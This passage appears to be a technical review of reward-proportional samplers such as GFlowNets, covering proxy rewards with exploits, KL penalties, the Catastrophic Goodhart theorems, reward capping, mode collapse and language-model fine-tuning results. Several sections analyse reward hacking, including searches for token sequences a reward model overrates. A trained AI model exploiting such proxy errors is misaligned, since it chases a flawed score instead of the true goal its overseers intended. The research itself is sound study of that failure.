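No exponent β gives more than about 13.5% good outputs. There are about 1,009 mediocre outputs for each good one, and raising β by 1 multiplies the odds of good over mediocre by 10, so good outputs outnumber mediocre ones in the samples only when β is above 3. But the same increase multiplies the odds of exploits over good outputs by 10. There are only 99 good outputs for each exploit, so exploits outnumber good outputs in the samples once β is above 2. The sampler therefore produces mostly mediocre outputs at low β and mostly exploits at high β, as a maximiser would.

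The outcome depends heavily on how much the proxy overrates the exploits. If their reward were 20 instead of 100, a β of about 4.2 would make 80% of the samples good. Proportional sampling can therefore still produce mostly good samples when the proxy's errors are moderate and affect only rare objects.

Even in the original example, testing a whole batch of 100 at β = 2.5 finds about 13 good outputs, while the maximiser's batch contains none. But many users rank the batch by the proxy and test only the top of the list, where the first 43 or so places are all exploits.

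### Choosing the exponent

Mediocre objects become a bigger problem as objects get longer. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) considers a sampler that has just built the best possible sequence and must either stop or add more pieces. Suppose the sequence is a protein with room for five more amino acids, each chosen from 20 types, which gives 3.2 million ways to fill those places. If each of the resulting proteins has a reward of 1 and the best sequence has a reward of 1,000, the sampler stops about once in 3,200 times at β = 1 and 24% of the time at β = 2.

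Both sides of this trade-off appear in practice. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023) reports that when the reward was simply the speedup from a schedule, finding fast schedules took too many samples to be practical. According to *Pretraining Generative Flow Networks with Inexpensive Rewards for Molecular Graph Generation* (2025), a low β slows the search for good molecules, while a high β makes the model over-exploit the ones it finds early. *QGFN* (2024) reports that a high β often makes training numerically unstable and can lead to mode collapse.

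The best exponent β also varies between similar tasks. In *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (2026), β = 1 did much worse than higher values on one RNA design task, and β = 20 gave the highest average reward. On a harder RNA task, β = 20 gave a higher average reward but was unstable, and β = 10 did best overall. One remedy is to train one network for a range of exponents and choose the exponent at sampling time, as *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* does.

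Jiralerspong and colleagues instead change the training objective so that large numbers of mediocre objects add less to the value of a partial object. In designing a 237-amino-acid fluorescent protein, the best version of their method found distinct candidates with an average score of 2.95, compared with 1.90 for a GFlowNet. They chose each method's settings from a search that included β from 4 to 256. A version without the new term achieved about half of the gain, so other changes to the training also contributed. The scores came from a proxy, and a sampler that concentrates on high proxy scores will also concentrate on objects whose scores are wrongly high.

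Choosing β well requires some true scores. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point as a method favours high proxy scores more strongly. In the million-output example, if exploits are worth nothing and the other rewards are correct, the average true value is 1.01 at β = 0, peaks at 1.87 near β = 2.3 and falls to 0.10 at β = 4. The proxy's average rises throughout, so it can't be used to find the peak.

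Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds the peak from a calibration sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. In a test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, random selection with a tuned temperature earned about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring of 50 answers. This supports sampling if the calibration sample includes the proxy's errors. In the million-output example, a thousand outputs drawn uniformly at random would include an exploit only about 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the true scores would keep improving as β rose, and the algorithm would choose an exponent far too high.

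### What a reference model adds

Defenders of sampling reply that nobody fine-tunes a language model by starting from a uniform distribution. With a KL penalty, the reference model's probabilities also weight the target distribution. Suppose that the reference model produces good outputs half the time, exploits once in a million times and mediocre outputs otherwise:

| β | Mediocre | Good | Exploits |
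|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | under 0.001% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 8 | under 0.001% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Any β from 1 to 4 now gives more than 90% good outputs. This is a strong reply, but the improvement comes from what the reference model has learned about good outputs, and it depends on exploits being rare under that model. If the reference model produced exploits 1% of the time and split the rest evenly, exploits would make up two thirds of the samples at β = 2.

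*GARDO* (2025), which deals with image-generating diffusion models, adds that when the reference model makes two outputs equally likely, the proxy alone determines which becomes more common. If the proxy ranks them wrongly, the worse one does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) likewise notes that near-optimal results require a good enough reference policy or proxy. Weakening the penalty to compensate for a poor reference policy can let the trained policy exploit the proxy again.

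Another option is to sharpen the reference model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) adds an adjustable temperature for the reference model to methods that sample from a reward-weighted distribution. In the example, if the outputs within each group are equally likely, squaring the reference probabilities before applying the reward raises the share of good outputs at β = 6 from 33% to more than 99.9%. Squaring also suppresses good outputs that the reference model rarely produces, so it reduces the variety that sampling was meant to provide.

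### Ratios between rewards must mean something

A maximiser chooses correctly as long as the right object has the highest reward, so applying an increasing function to every reward, such as adding a constant, does not change its choice. A proportional sampler also needs the ratios between rewards to be correct. The next table shows the largest share of good outputs that any β can achieve with a uniform reference model when the scores in the million-output example change but their order does not.

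| Change to the scores | Mediocre, good, exploit | Best β | Largest share of good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 10, 100 | 2.5 | 13.5% |
| Square them | 1, 100, 10,000 | 1.25 | 13.5% |
| Add 9 | 10, 19, 109 | 4.4 | 1.2% |
| Subtract 0.9 | 0.1, 9.1, 99.1 | 1.8 | 49% |
| Take 1 + log₁₀ | 1, 2, 3 | 11 | 42% |
| Take the exponential | e, e^10, e^100 | 0.09 | 0.2% |

Squaring the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so it does no harm if one tunes β afterwards. The other changes have large effects that no choice of β can undo. Taking the exponential means treating the scores as r instead of R, and recent papers on language models already differ on which to use. The ranking of the outputs is the same in every row, so it can't show which scale to use.

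*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves general results of this kind. The set of optimal policies stays the same under any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal. The policy from entropy-regularised reinforcement learning stays the same only under a much smaller set of changes. These can move reward along a trajectory, or between chance outcomes of one action, but must preserve the differences in value between the available choices. For finished objects, this allows adding a constant to r but not rescaling it.

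Human comparisons can supply some information about scale. Researchers usually train reward models for language by assuming that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability exp(r₁)/[exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]. If 73% of people prefer answer 1, then r₁ − r₂ is about 1. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons reveal the sizes of differences when people make errors in this way, but reveal little beyond the order when people make no errors. The result requires unlimited data and errors that follow the assumed probabilities exactly.

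Even if the reward's scale is measured correctly, it may not be the right scale for sampling. At λ = 1, a difference of 1 in r makes answer 1 appear 2.7 times as often as answer 2. That ratio is reasonable if the aim is to reflect how people's preferences are divided. But if the 27% who preferred answer 2 made a mistake, there is no reason to produce that answer at all.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

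In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty can protect against a reward with very large errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The answer depends on how quickly the probability of exceeding a given score under the reference model falls as that score rises. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of the score, and light-tailed otherwise.

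Their first theorem covers any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean. For any M and any ε > 0, some other distribution has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. The proof raises the total probability of all scores above a high threshold t to c/t. Since each of these scores exceeds t, they contribute at least c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose, and with heavy tails this product goes to zero as t grows.

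For example, suppose scores start at 1 and exceed t with probability 1/t³, so their average is 1.5. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the new distribution gives scores above 1,000 a probability of 1%, which raises the average to about 16.5 with a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising t to 1,000,000 leaves the average at about 16.5 but lowers the KL divergence to 0.0003. If scores exceeded t with probability e^−t instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 at both thresholds.

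The second theorem is that, with light tails, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited increase in the average, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The third extends the first to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies with almost no KL divergence have an arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true value than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

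Unlike these three theorems, a fourth, more hopeful one requires the error to be independent of the true value. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as the penalty weight λ goes to zero. The optimal policy's weight exp((V + X)/λ) is the product of exp(V/λ) and exp(X/λ), so when X and V are independent, the policy favours high true values exactly as it would without the error. If V and X are independent bell curves with mean 0 and V has a standard deviation of 1, the average true value is 1/λ however large the errors are.

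#### What carries over to samplers

The low-KL policies in the first theorem are not the optimum of any sampling objective, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome in practice depends on training. But when the scores r are heavy-tailed, there is no target distribution to sample from, because the partition function Z, which is the reference model's average of exp(r/λ), is infinite for every λ.

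In practice, the space of outputs is usually finite, so Z is finite too, but the highest scores dominate it. Among a million equally likely outputs whose scores follow the 1/t³ tail, the highest score will typically be near 100 and the second highest near 79. With λ = 1, the top output is about a billion times as likely to be sampled as the second, so the sampler behaves like a maximiser.

When the same scores are used as values of R, the top output is only 1.26 times as likely as the runner-up at β = 1. The logarithm of a score with this tail is light-tailed, and Z is finite for β below 3, even in an infinite space. Sampling in proportion to R is therefore much less sensitive to heavy tails than sampling in proportion to exp(r/λ), at least for small exponents, but it produces more mediocre outputs.

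#### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly like bell curves, which are light-tailed. An outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were light-tailed too.

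Random samples rarely include the most extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama would almost never produce it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the space, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Still, the evidence is against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models.

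Light tails don't make a proxy safe, however. Leo Gao and colleagues found in earlier experiments that training too hard on a reward model lowers the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in these models depend on the true value. They give an example with light tails and an error that averages zero at every true value. The true value, V, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A very high proxy score then almost always comes from a large error on an object of middling true value. As we raise the proxy score an object needs to be kept, the average true value of the kept objects goes to zero. The million-output example also has no heavy tail, since no reward exceeds 100, but its errors are all on worthless outputs.

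Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, gave a proxy reward heavier tails. They raised the size of each proxy score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of all answers. They then fine-tuned a small language model on these scores with GRPO and a KL penalty, using a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. With the higher powers, the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. Part of this effect may come from a relatively weaker penalty, because the 8th power turns a score of 2 into 256 while the penalty weight stays the same. The result still shows, in a real training run, that changing the scale of a reward can matter even when the ranking is preserved.

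### Capping or lowering the reward

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily. The optimal policy gives no probability to outputs whose score r is below a threshold t, and multiplies the reference probability of the others by a power of r − t. At order 2 the power is 1, so the policy samples in proportion to r − t instead of its exponential. In their experiments, the stand-in for the true reward usually rose and levelled off instead of collapsing.

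In the million-output example, with a uniform reference model and a threshold of 1, this policy produces 90% good outputs and 10% exploits. But a weak enough penalty raises the threshold above 10, and the policy then produces only exploits. So the improvement again depends on tuning.

Capping the reward is simpler. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If we cap the reward at 10 in the example, exploits and good outputs get the same reward. At β = 4, 90% of the samples are then good and 0.9% are exploits, and the share of good outputs approaches 99% as β grows. With a cap of 50, the share of good outputs never exceeds about 31% at any β. The cap works well only if someone knows roughly how high a genuine reward can be.

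A cap also removes real differences between rewards above it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward, profit, is heavy-tailed. With a capped reward, the agent would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses.

A more selective approach is to lower the reward only where the proxy is uncertain. Under the adjustment described in the previous section, with τ = 1, the exploits' log-reward would need a standard deviation of about 2.1 to lower their reward from 100 to 10. An ensemble of reward models can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues combine several models in a weighted product, calibrate the weights to limit exploitation, and report that this improves robustness while preserving performance. Suppose a second reward model gives exploits a reward of 1 and gives everything else the same reward as the first model. With equal weights, the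 combined reward is the square root of the product, which is 10 for both exploits and good outputs. But if the second model has the same error as the first, the combined reward for an exploit is still 100.

These corrections also help a maximiser. When exploits and good outputs both score 10, a maximiser that breaks ties at random produces good outputs 99% of the time, compared with 90% for the sampler at β = 4. If the correction lowers the exploits' score below 10, the maximiser produces only good outputs. Sampling may still offer more variety when the good outputs have unequal scores, but the protection against exploits comes from the corrected reward.

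## Do trained samplers reach the distribution they aim at?

The proofs for GFlowNets guarantee sampling in proportion to reward only if the training loss is zero on every trajectory, including those never visited during training. In practice, trained samplers often miss parts of the target distribution, even on small problems.

### A chain with two good ends

Malek, Laajil and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, use a simple example with 100 states in a row. A builder starts at the first state, and at each state it either stops or moves on to the next. Stopping at either end earns a reward of 101, and stopping anywhere in between earns 1. The rewards add up to 300, so a correct sampler stops at each end 34% of the time.

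An untrained policy that stops half the time at each state reaches the far end with a probability of about 10^-30. Training raises this probability as the sampler learns about the middle states, but it also makes long trajectories rarer. A sampler that fits the first ten states perfectly and has learned no others stops at the first state 92% of the time (101/110). Malek and colleagues used trajectory balance (TB) to train a sampler on its own trajectories. The sampler needed about 190,000 trajectories to reach the far end and had not converged after 200,000. Standard fixes, such as taking some steps at random, were not enough.

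This problem doesn't show up in the loss. For example, a sampler could stop at the first state with probability 101/199, stop at each middle state with probability 1/199, and never reach the far end. With Z = 199, its TB loss is zero on every trajectory it produces, yet it misses a third of the target distribution. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) describes the same problem in larger spaces, where the loss can look converged while the sampler is badly wrong about modes it hasn't discovered.

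A sampler can also produce an object too rarely even when that object has appeared in training. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Backward Policy for GFlowNets*, give an example with two objects. One has a reward of 1 and can be built in three orders, and the other has a reward of 1/2 and can be built in only one. The backward policy assigns a third of the first object's reward to each of its orders. If only one of those three orders has appeared in training, the sampler can satisfy the TB condition on all the training data by producing the first object 40% of the time and the second 60%. The correct shares are 67% and 33%. Jang and colleagues therefore train the backward policy to assign nearly all of an object's reward to the orders that have appeared in training. This doesn't change the target, because any backward policy is valid.

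### Too many low rewards

Early GFlowNet papers mostly counted the good objects that a sampler found. In 2023, *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* instead checked whether samplers matched their target distributions. It used five tasks in which the average reward under the target, Σ R(x)²/Z, can be computed exactly, and compared this with the average reward of the sampler's draws. It also compared the distribution of rewards under the target with that of the draws, using the Anderson–Darling statistic, a standard test of fit.

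The samplers' average reward started well below the target distribution's, because an untrained network chooses almost at random and most objects have low rewards. It then rose slowly. One task was to design eight-letter DNA sequences. Only 65,536 such sequences exist, and the sampler drew 800,000 during training, about twelve per possible sequence, yet its average reward levelled off at 98% of the target's. With ten letters, it levelled off at 78%. The samplers reached the target average on the other three tasks, but this took about 46,000 rounds of training for molecules scored by docking.

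The 2021 molecule sampler had the same fault. A plot of its log-probability against log-reward had a slope of 0.58 instead of 1, so a molecule with ten times the reward appeared only about four times as often.

The 2023 study proposed three remedies. The first, prioritised replay, trains repeatedly on the best objects found so far. The second bases the policy's choice on the state that each step would lead to, as well as the current state. The third, guided trajectory balance, directs more flow through fragments that high-reward objects have in common. On the docking task, replay cut the rounds needed to reach the target average from 45,840 to 19,390. Adding the second remedy cut them to 9,920, and adding the third to 5,570. Only the full combination reached the target average on eight-letter DNA. On ten-letter DNA, however, replay alone reached 80% and the full combination only 73%.

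### How an error spreads

da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, ask how much damage a single violation of the balance conditions does. They measure it by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. A distance of 0.2 means that 20% of the probability is in the wrong place.

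The effect of an error at one step on the sampler's distribution depends on how much flow passes through that step. Consider a sampler that makes ten two-way choices and can produce 1,024 objects with equal rewards. If it takes one option with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2 at the first choice, the total variation distance from the target distribution is 17%. If it makes the same error at only one of the 512 states before the last choice, the distance is 0.03%. The detailed balance loss on the faulty steps is the same in both cases.

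More generally, suppose the network sends an excess flow δ into one state and passes it on to the objects below. If the correct total flow is F(s₀), the excess makes up a share δ/(F(s₀) + δ) of all samples. da Silva and colleagues prove that

share × (1 − P) ≤ total variation distance ≤ share × (1 − p)

where P is the target probability of all the objects below that state, and p is that of the least likely one. The distance is smallest when the excess spreads over those objects in proportion to their rewards, and largest when it all lands on the least likely one.

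Da Silva and colleagues used this analysis to reweight the detailed balance loss, dividing each step's loss by the number of objects the builder can still reach after it. Training converged faster on evolutionary trees and sets, where the early steps had dominated the loss, and about as fast as before on grids and sequences. They acknowledge that they chose the weights heuristically. The weighting makes early steps count less, which is surprising if errors there can do the most damage.

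Some errors remain no matter how long training lasts. Samplers for molecules and other graphs often use a graph neural network, which describes each node by combining information from its neighbours. If the network gives two places in a graph the same description, the policy must give the same probability to building at either one. When the two steps lead to objects with rewards of 4 and 8, the sampler produces them equally often, although it should produce the second twice as often. da Silva and colleagues confirmed this on graphs of eight nodes in which every node has three neighbours. The two possible results had rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, and the sampler's error stayed at 0.4 throughout training. A policy that also used the graph resulting from each step as input learned the right probabilities. The standard network does not have this limit when all the objects are trees.

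### Measuring the fit

In a large space, nobody can compute the total variation distance directly, so researchers use substitutes. Most of these can give a good score to a sampler that is clearly wrong, as the earlier example of objects A, B and C shows. Their rewards are 5, 4 and 1, so a correct sampler would draw them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, for an average reward of 4.2.

| Measure | A wrong sampler with a perfect score |
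|---|---|
| Number of high-reward objects found | A, B and C equally often |
| Average reward equal to the target's | A 20%, B 80%, C never |
| Average reward at least as high as the target's | A every time |
| Rank correlation of probability with reward | A 90.3%, B 9.7%, C almost never |
| Linear correlation of log-probability with log-reward | The same |
| Total variation distance or L1 error | None |

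The fourth and fifth rows use the sampler for β = 10. Its log-probabilities rank the objects correctly and lie on a straight line when plotted against log-reward, so both correlations are 1. The error would show in the slope of that line, which is 10 instead of 1.

A count of modes is especially weak evidence of proportional sampling, because it doesn't measure how often the sampler produces each mode or how much probability it gives to low-reward objects. If researchers count over all of training, a mode is included even if the sampler produced it only once. The criterion for finding a mode can also be loose. For the earlier task with 60 hidden targets of 120 bits, *Beyond Squared Error* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a target as found once the sampler has produced any sequence within 30 bits of it. Under the paper's reward formula, such a sequence can have a reward about 10^13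 times smaller than the target's.

da Silva and colleagues tested these measures on two GFlowNet variants that add estimated rewards for partial objects. If training doesn't force the flow at each finished object to equal its reward, these variants sample in proportion to the reward times an arbitrary learned factor, even at zero loss. Yet they found more high-reward objects than a standard TB sampler, and their 100 best objects had a higher average reward. They also scored 100% on an "accuracy" measure that divides the average sampled reward by the target's and caps the result at 100%. The TB sampler, which was closer to the target, scored between 81% and 97%. da Silva and colleagues suspect that some published results for these variants came from training without the constraint.

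Their alternative, flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS), draws a random batch of objects and rescales both the sampler's probabilities and the rewards so that each add up to 1 within the batch. It then computes the total variation distance between the two sets of shares and averages it over many batches. The rescaling cancels Z, so FCS can be computed without it. For a batch of A and B, the sampler in the table's second row has shares of 20% and 80%, while the correct shares are 56% and 44%. FCS is zero only for a correct sampler, provided every possible batch has some chance of being drawn. On two tasks small enough to compute the true distance, FCS had rank correlations with it of 0.99 and 0.90 and took up to a thousand times less computation. In a very large space, though, random batches will seldom contain an object from a rare mode, so FCS can miss the same modes that training missed.

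Even the L1 error can mislead, because papers often average it over all the cells of a grid, which makes the same total error look smaller on a larger grid. Malek and colleagues report an average error of 0.00146 for on-policy TB on a 32 × 32 grid and 0.000072 on a 144 × 144 grid. Multiplying each figure by the number of cells gives a total error of about 1.5 on both grids. A sampler that has found only one of four equally good corners has this total error, so the sampler had collapsed equally badly on both grids. *GFlowState* (2026), a tool for visualising training, helps developers spot when a sampler settles on one corner in this way.

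### The shape of the loss

Hu and colleagues replace the square in the GFlowNet losses with other convex functions whose minimum is at zero. They show that these losses have the same optimum but correct errors in a different order. Let t be the logarithm of the ratio between the flow a trajectory should carry and the flow it does carry. The table gives the loss for a trajectory that is too rare or too common by a factor of 1,000.

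| Loss | Formula | Too rare | Too common | Matching divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | t²/2 | 24 | 24 | Reverse KL |
| Linex(1) | e^t − t − 1 | 992 | 6 | Forward KL |
| Linex(1/2) | 4e^(t/2) − 2t − 4 | 109 | 10 | Hellinger |
| Shifted-Cosh | e^t + e^(−t) − 2 | 998 | 998 | Forward KL plus a chi-squared term |

Hu and colleagues call a loss zero-forcing if its best fit never produces an object with zero reward, and zero-avoiding if its best fit never leaves out an object with positive reward. The squared loss is zero-forcing, Linex(1) is zero-avoiding, Shifted-Cosh is both and Linex(1/2) is neither. In theory these properties matter only when the network can't represent the target exactly, but in the experiments they also had an effect during training.

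The squared loss penalizes oversampling and undersampling equally on any single trajectory, but their effects on the average loss differ because the average is taken over the sampler's own trajectories. If an object should appear 10% of the time but appears once in a million draws, it adds about 0.00007 to the average squared loss and 0.1 to the average Linex(1) loss. However, the 0.1 comes from a loss of about 100,000 on one trajectory in a million, and a short training run will probably never include that trajectory. A zero-avoiding loss such as Linex(1) therefore helps most with modes that the sampler already reaches occasionally.

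On the 120-bit task, TB with the squared loss found all 60 targets in one run out of five, while TB with Linex(1) found them all in every run. But the squared loss had the better rank correlation between probability and reward, 0.81 against 0.74. Hu and colleagues left collapsed runs out of the correlations, which favours the squared loss because only its runs sometimes collapsed. On a five-dimensional grid, the squared loss failed completely, while the others usually worked. On a four-dimensional grid, the squared loss was the slowest, but all four losses ended with almost the same error.

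### A second sampler that explores

A different loss can't correct errors on trajectories that never appear in training. Several recent methods therefore train a second GFlowNet to supply them. Malek and colleagues give this auxiliary sampler the reward

R_aux = R + λ × (the main sampler's loss)

so that it favours trajectories that the main sampler fits badly. The main sampler trains off-policy on a mixture of its own trajectories and the auxiliary's. The loss keeps changing as the main sampler learns, and including R makes the auxiliary's training more stable.

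On a 128 × 128 grid, the total variation distance was 75% for on-policy trajectory balance (TB) and about 7% with the auxiliary sampler. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 positions per side, the auxiliary sampler reduced it from 94% to 7%. A rival method that rewards the auxiliary sampler for novelty did about equally well on the grids.

The loss-guided method was clearly better at writing balanced strings of brackets, producing 7,553 different valid strings of length 48, compared with 54 for on-policy TB and 35 for the novelty method. Malek and colleagues suggest that the novelty method sends the sampler to new strings even when the network can already handle them by generalising, whereas the loss-guided method is less likely to do so because the loss on those strings is low.

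At a length of 24, on-policy TB produced 15,309 different valid strings and the other sampler produced 7,770, probably because the number of draws differed, not the quality of the samplers. Both gave valid strings almost exactly the right total probability. There are 208,012 valid strings of this length, so a sampler that chose evenly among them would produce roughly 15,300 different ones in 16,000 draws and 7,800 in 8,000.

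The method's auxiliary reward depends on the whole trajectory, while GFlowNet theory assumes a reward that depends only on the finished object. Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025) acknowledge this theoretical flaw in an earlier version of the paper.

Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, object that explorers guided by loss or novelty still waste samples on regions that the main sampler already fits well. Their method, adaptive complementary exploration (ACE), excludes those regions from the explorer's target. It treats an object as covered if the main sampler gives it at least a fraction α of the flow it should have, that is, if Z times its probability is at least αR(x). The explorer's target is zero for covered objects and proportional to R(x)^β for the rest. The explorer's loss on a trajectory is

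( log [ Z_E P_F / (R^β P_B) + c ] )²

where Z_E, P_F and P_B belong to the explorer, and c is 1 for a covered object and 0 otherwise. When c is 0, this is the ordinary TB loss. When c is 1, the loss is zero only if the explorer never follows that trajectory.

If α = 0.2, β = 1 and the main sampler fits every state of the chain except the far end, the explorer's target is the far end alone, and a fully trained explorer has Z_E = 101. ACE gives the main sampler's own trajectories a weight of Z/(Z + Z_E), which is 199/300 or 66%. The explorer's trajectories get the other 34%, exactly the share of the target that the main sampler was missing. The explorer still has to find the far end, but its loss now penalises stopping before it gets there. If α is at most 1, Z_E falls to zero once the main sampler is correct, and the explorer no longer affects training.

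On a 16 × 16 grid, ACE approached the target distribution faster than the loss-guided and novelty-guided explorers that Dall'Antonia and colleagues tested. In a search for antimicrobial peptides of up to ten amino acids, it found about ten times as many sequences with a predicted activity of at least 95%. The grid result is better evidence of proportional sampling, because the peptide result only counts high-scoring sequences. ACE uses a single random backward trajectory to decide whether an object is covered, so it will sometimes misjudge objects that can be built in many orders.

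*Mixture of GFlowNets* trains a population of samplers because every sampler will miss some modes. If each of five samplers independently has a 50% chance of missing a given mode, all five miss it about 3% of the time. The benefit depends on making the samplers miss different modes, because five that miss the same ones are no better than one.

### Shared beginnings in language models

Language models build text in only one order, but fine-tuned models still collapse. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (Wang, Lu and Wang, 2026) describes two forms of collapse. In prefix collapse, different outputs begin almost identically. In length bias, outputs are systematically too short or too long.

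They blame the training signal and the replay buffer, which stores past outputs for reuse in training. TB uses the reward only at the end of an output, so a few high-reward outputs repeatedly reinforce the beginnings they share. A buffer that keeps only the highest-reward outputs makes this worse.

Subtrajectory balance gives earlier feedback, but it also lets a language model reduce the loss by changing its stopping probabilities instead of writing better text. This is possible because the model can stop after any token, so the loss computes the flow through a partial text as that text's reward divided by the model's probability of stopping there. In one test, the average log-probability of stopping fell to about −80.

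Wang and colleagues' method, RapTB, keeps the trajectory balance (TB) loss and adds a term computed over every prefix of the output. Each prefix gets credit for the best rewards that appear later in the same output. The added term shifts the optimum slightly. If its weighted value for a correct sampler is C, the TB loss at RapTB's optimum is at most C, and C shrinks to zero as the term's weight does. A separate change, submodular replay, fills the replay buffer with outputs chosen for high reward, variety and a range of lengths.

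Researchers fine-tuned a model with a billion parameters to write arithmetic expressions equal to 24. There are about 6,400 solutions, so they could compare the sampler's output with the full set. The table shows how many different solutions each method produced.

| Contents of the replay buffer | TB | RapTB |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rewards | 5 | 247 |
| Submodular selection | 642 | 1,337 |
| Drawn from all the solutions | 5,198 | 5,221 |

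When the buffer covers all the solutions, the two losses do almost equally well, so most of the collapse comes from the data the model trains on, as it did on the chain. Nobody can build such a buffer when the solutions are unknown, and there RapTB's extra term makes a large difference.

Again, the sampler that found more solutions did not have the better fit. With submodular replay, RapTB found twice as many solutions as TB, but its forward KL divergence from the full set was 0.62, compared with 0.44 for TB. Reverse KL was about the same for both.

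On a task of completing drug-like molecules, RapTB with submodular replay raised the average score from TB's 0.72 to 0.84 and the average length from 3 tokens to 7. 99% of its molecules were valid, compared with 33% for subtrajectory balance. Subtrajectory balance produced more valid molecules with larger models, from 31% with 3 billion parameters to 39% with 8 billion and 80% with 32 billion.

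## Do these methods keep language models from collapsing onto few answers?

Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and colleagues fine-tuned language models with GFlowNet losses in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2023). Their tasks included filling in the missing middle of a text and writing the reasoning between a question and its answer. A language model writes from left to right, so it can't easily fit the middle to a given ending, but it can assign a probability to the beginning, middle and ending together. By Bayes' rule, the right distribution over middles is proportional to that probability, which can therefore serve as the reward R with β = 1.

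Brian Bartoldson, Siddarth Venkatraman and colleagues used trajectory balance (TB) to speed up fine-tuning in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025). Some machines keep generating answers while others train the model on stored ones, so neither group has to wait. *GFlowPO* (2026), which uses GFlowNets to write prompts, cites diversity and efficient off-policy sampling as advantages of GFlowNets for language models. Diversity has been harder to demonstrate, partly because researchers usually score reasoning tasks by accuracy.

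### FlowRL's loss and results

FlowRL, the method of Zhu and colleagues, trains language models on maths and programming problems with a modified TB loss. For a prompt x and an answer y of |y| tokens, the loss is

L = w × ( log Z(x) + (1/|y|) log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − βr̂ )²

There is no backward policy because a text can be built in only one order. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and r̂ is an answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO. The weight w corrects for answers that came from a slightly older version of the model. A small network, trained from scratch alongside the language model, estimates log Z from the prompt.

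The factor 1/|y| stabilizes training. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over as many as 8,000 tokens, and Zhu and colleagues found that the gradients exploded without the factor. They set β to 15, which gave the best accuracy of the values they tried.

For maths, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage accuracy, averaged over 16 answers to each problem.

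| Benchmark | FlowRL 32B | GRPO 32B | PPO 32B | FlowRL 7B | GRPO 7B | PPO 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 24.0 | 23.1 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.9 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 54.5 | 64.5 | 63.4 |
| MATH-500 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 69.2 | 67.0 | 57.1 | 58.0 |
| Minerva | 38.2 | 19.0 | 28.8 | 31.4 | 23.1 | 26.5 |
| Olympiad | 51.8 | 34.9 | 37.9 | 34.6 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
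| Average | 48.4 | 38.3 | 43.3 | 35.6 | 32.5 | 32.0 |

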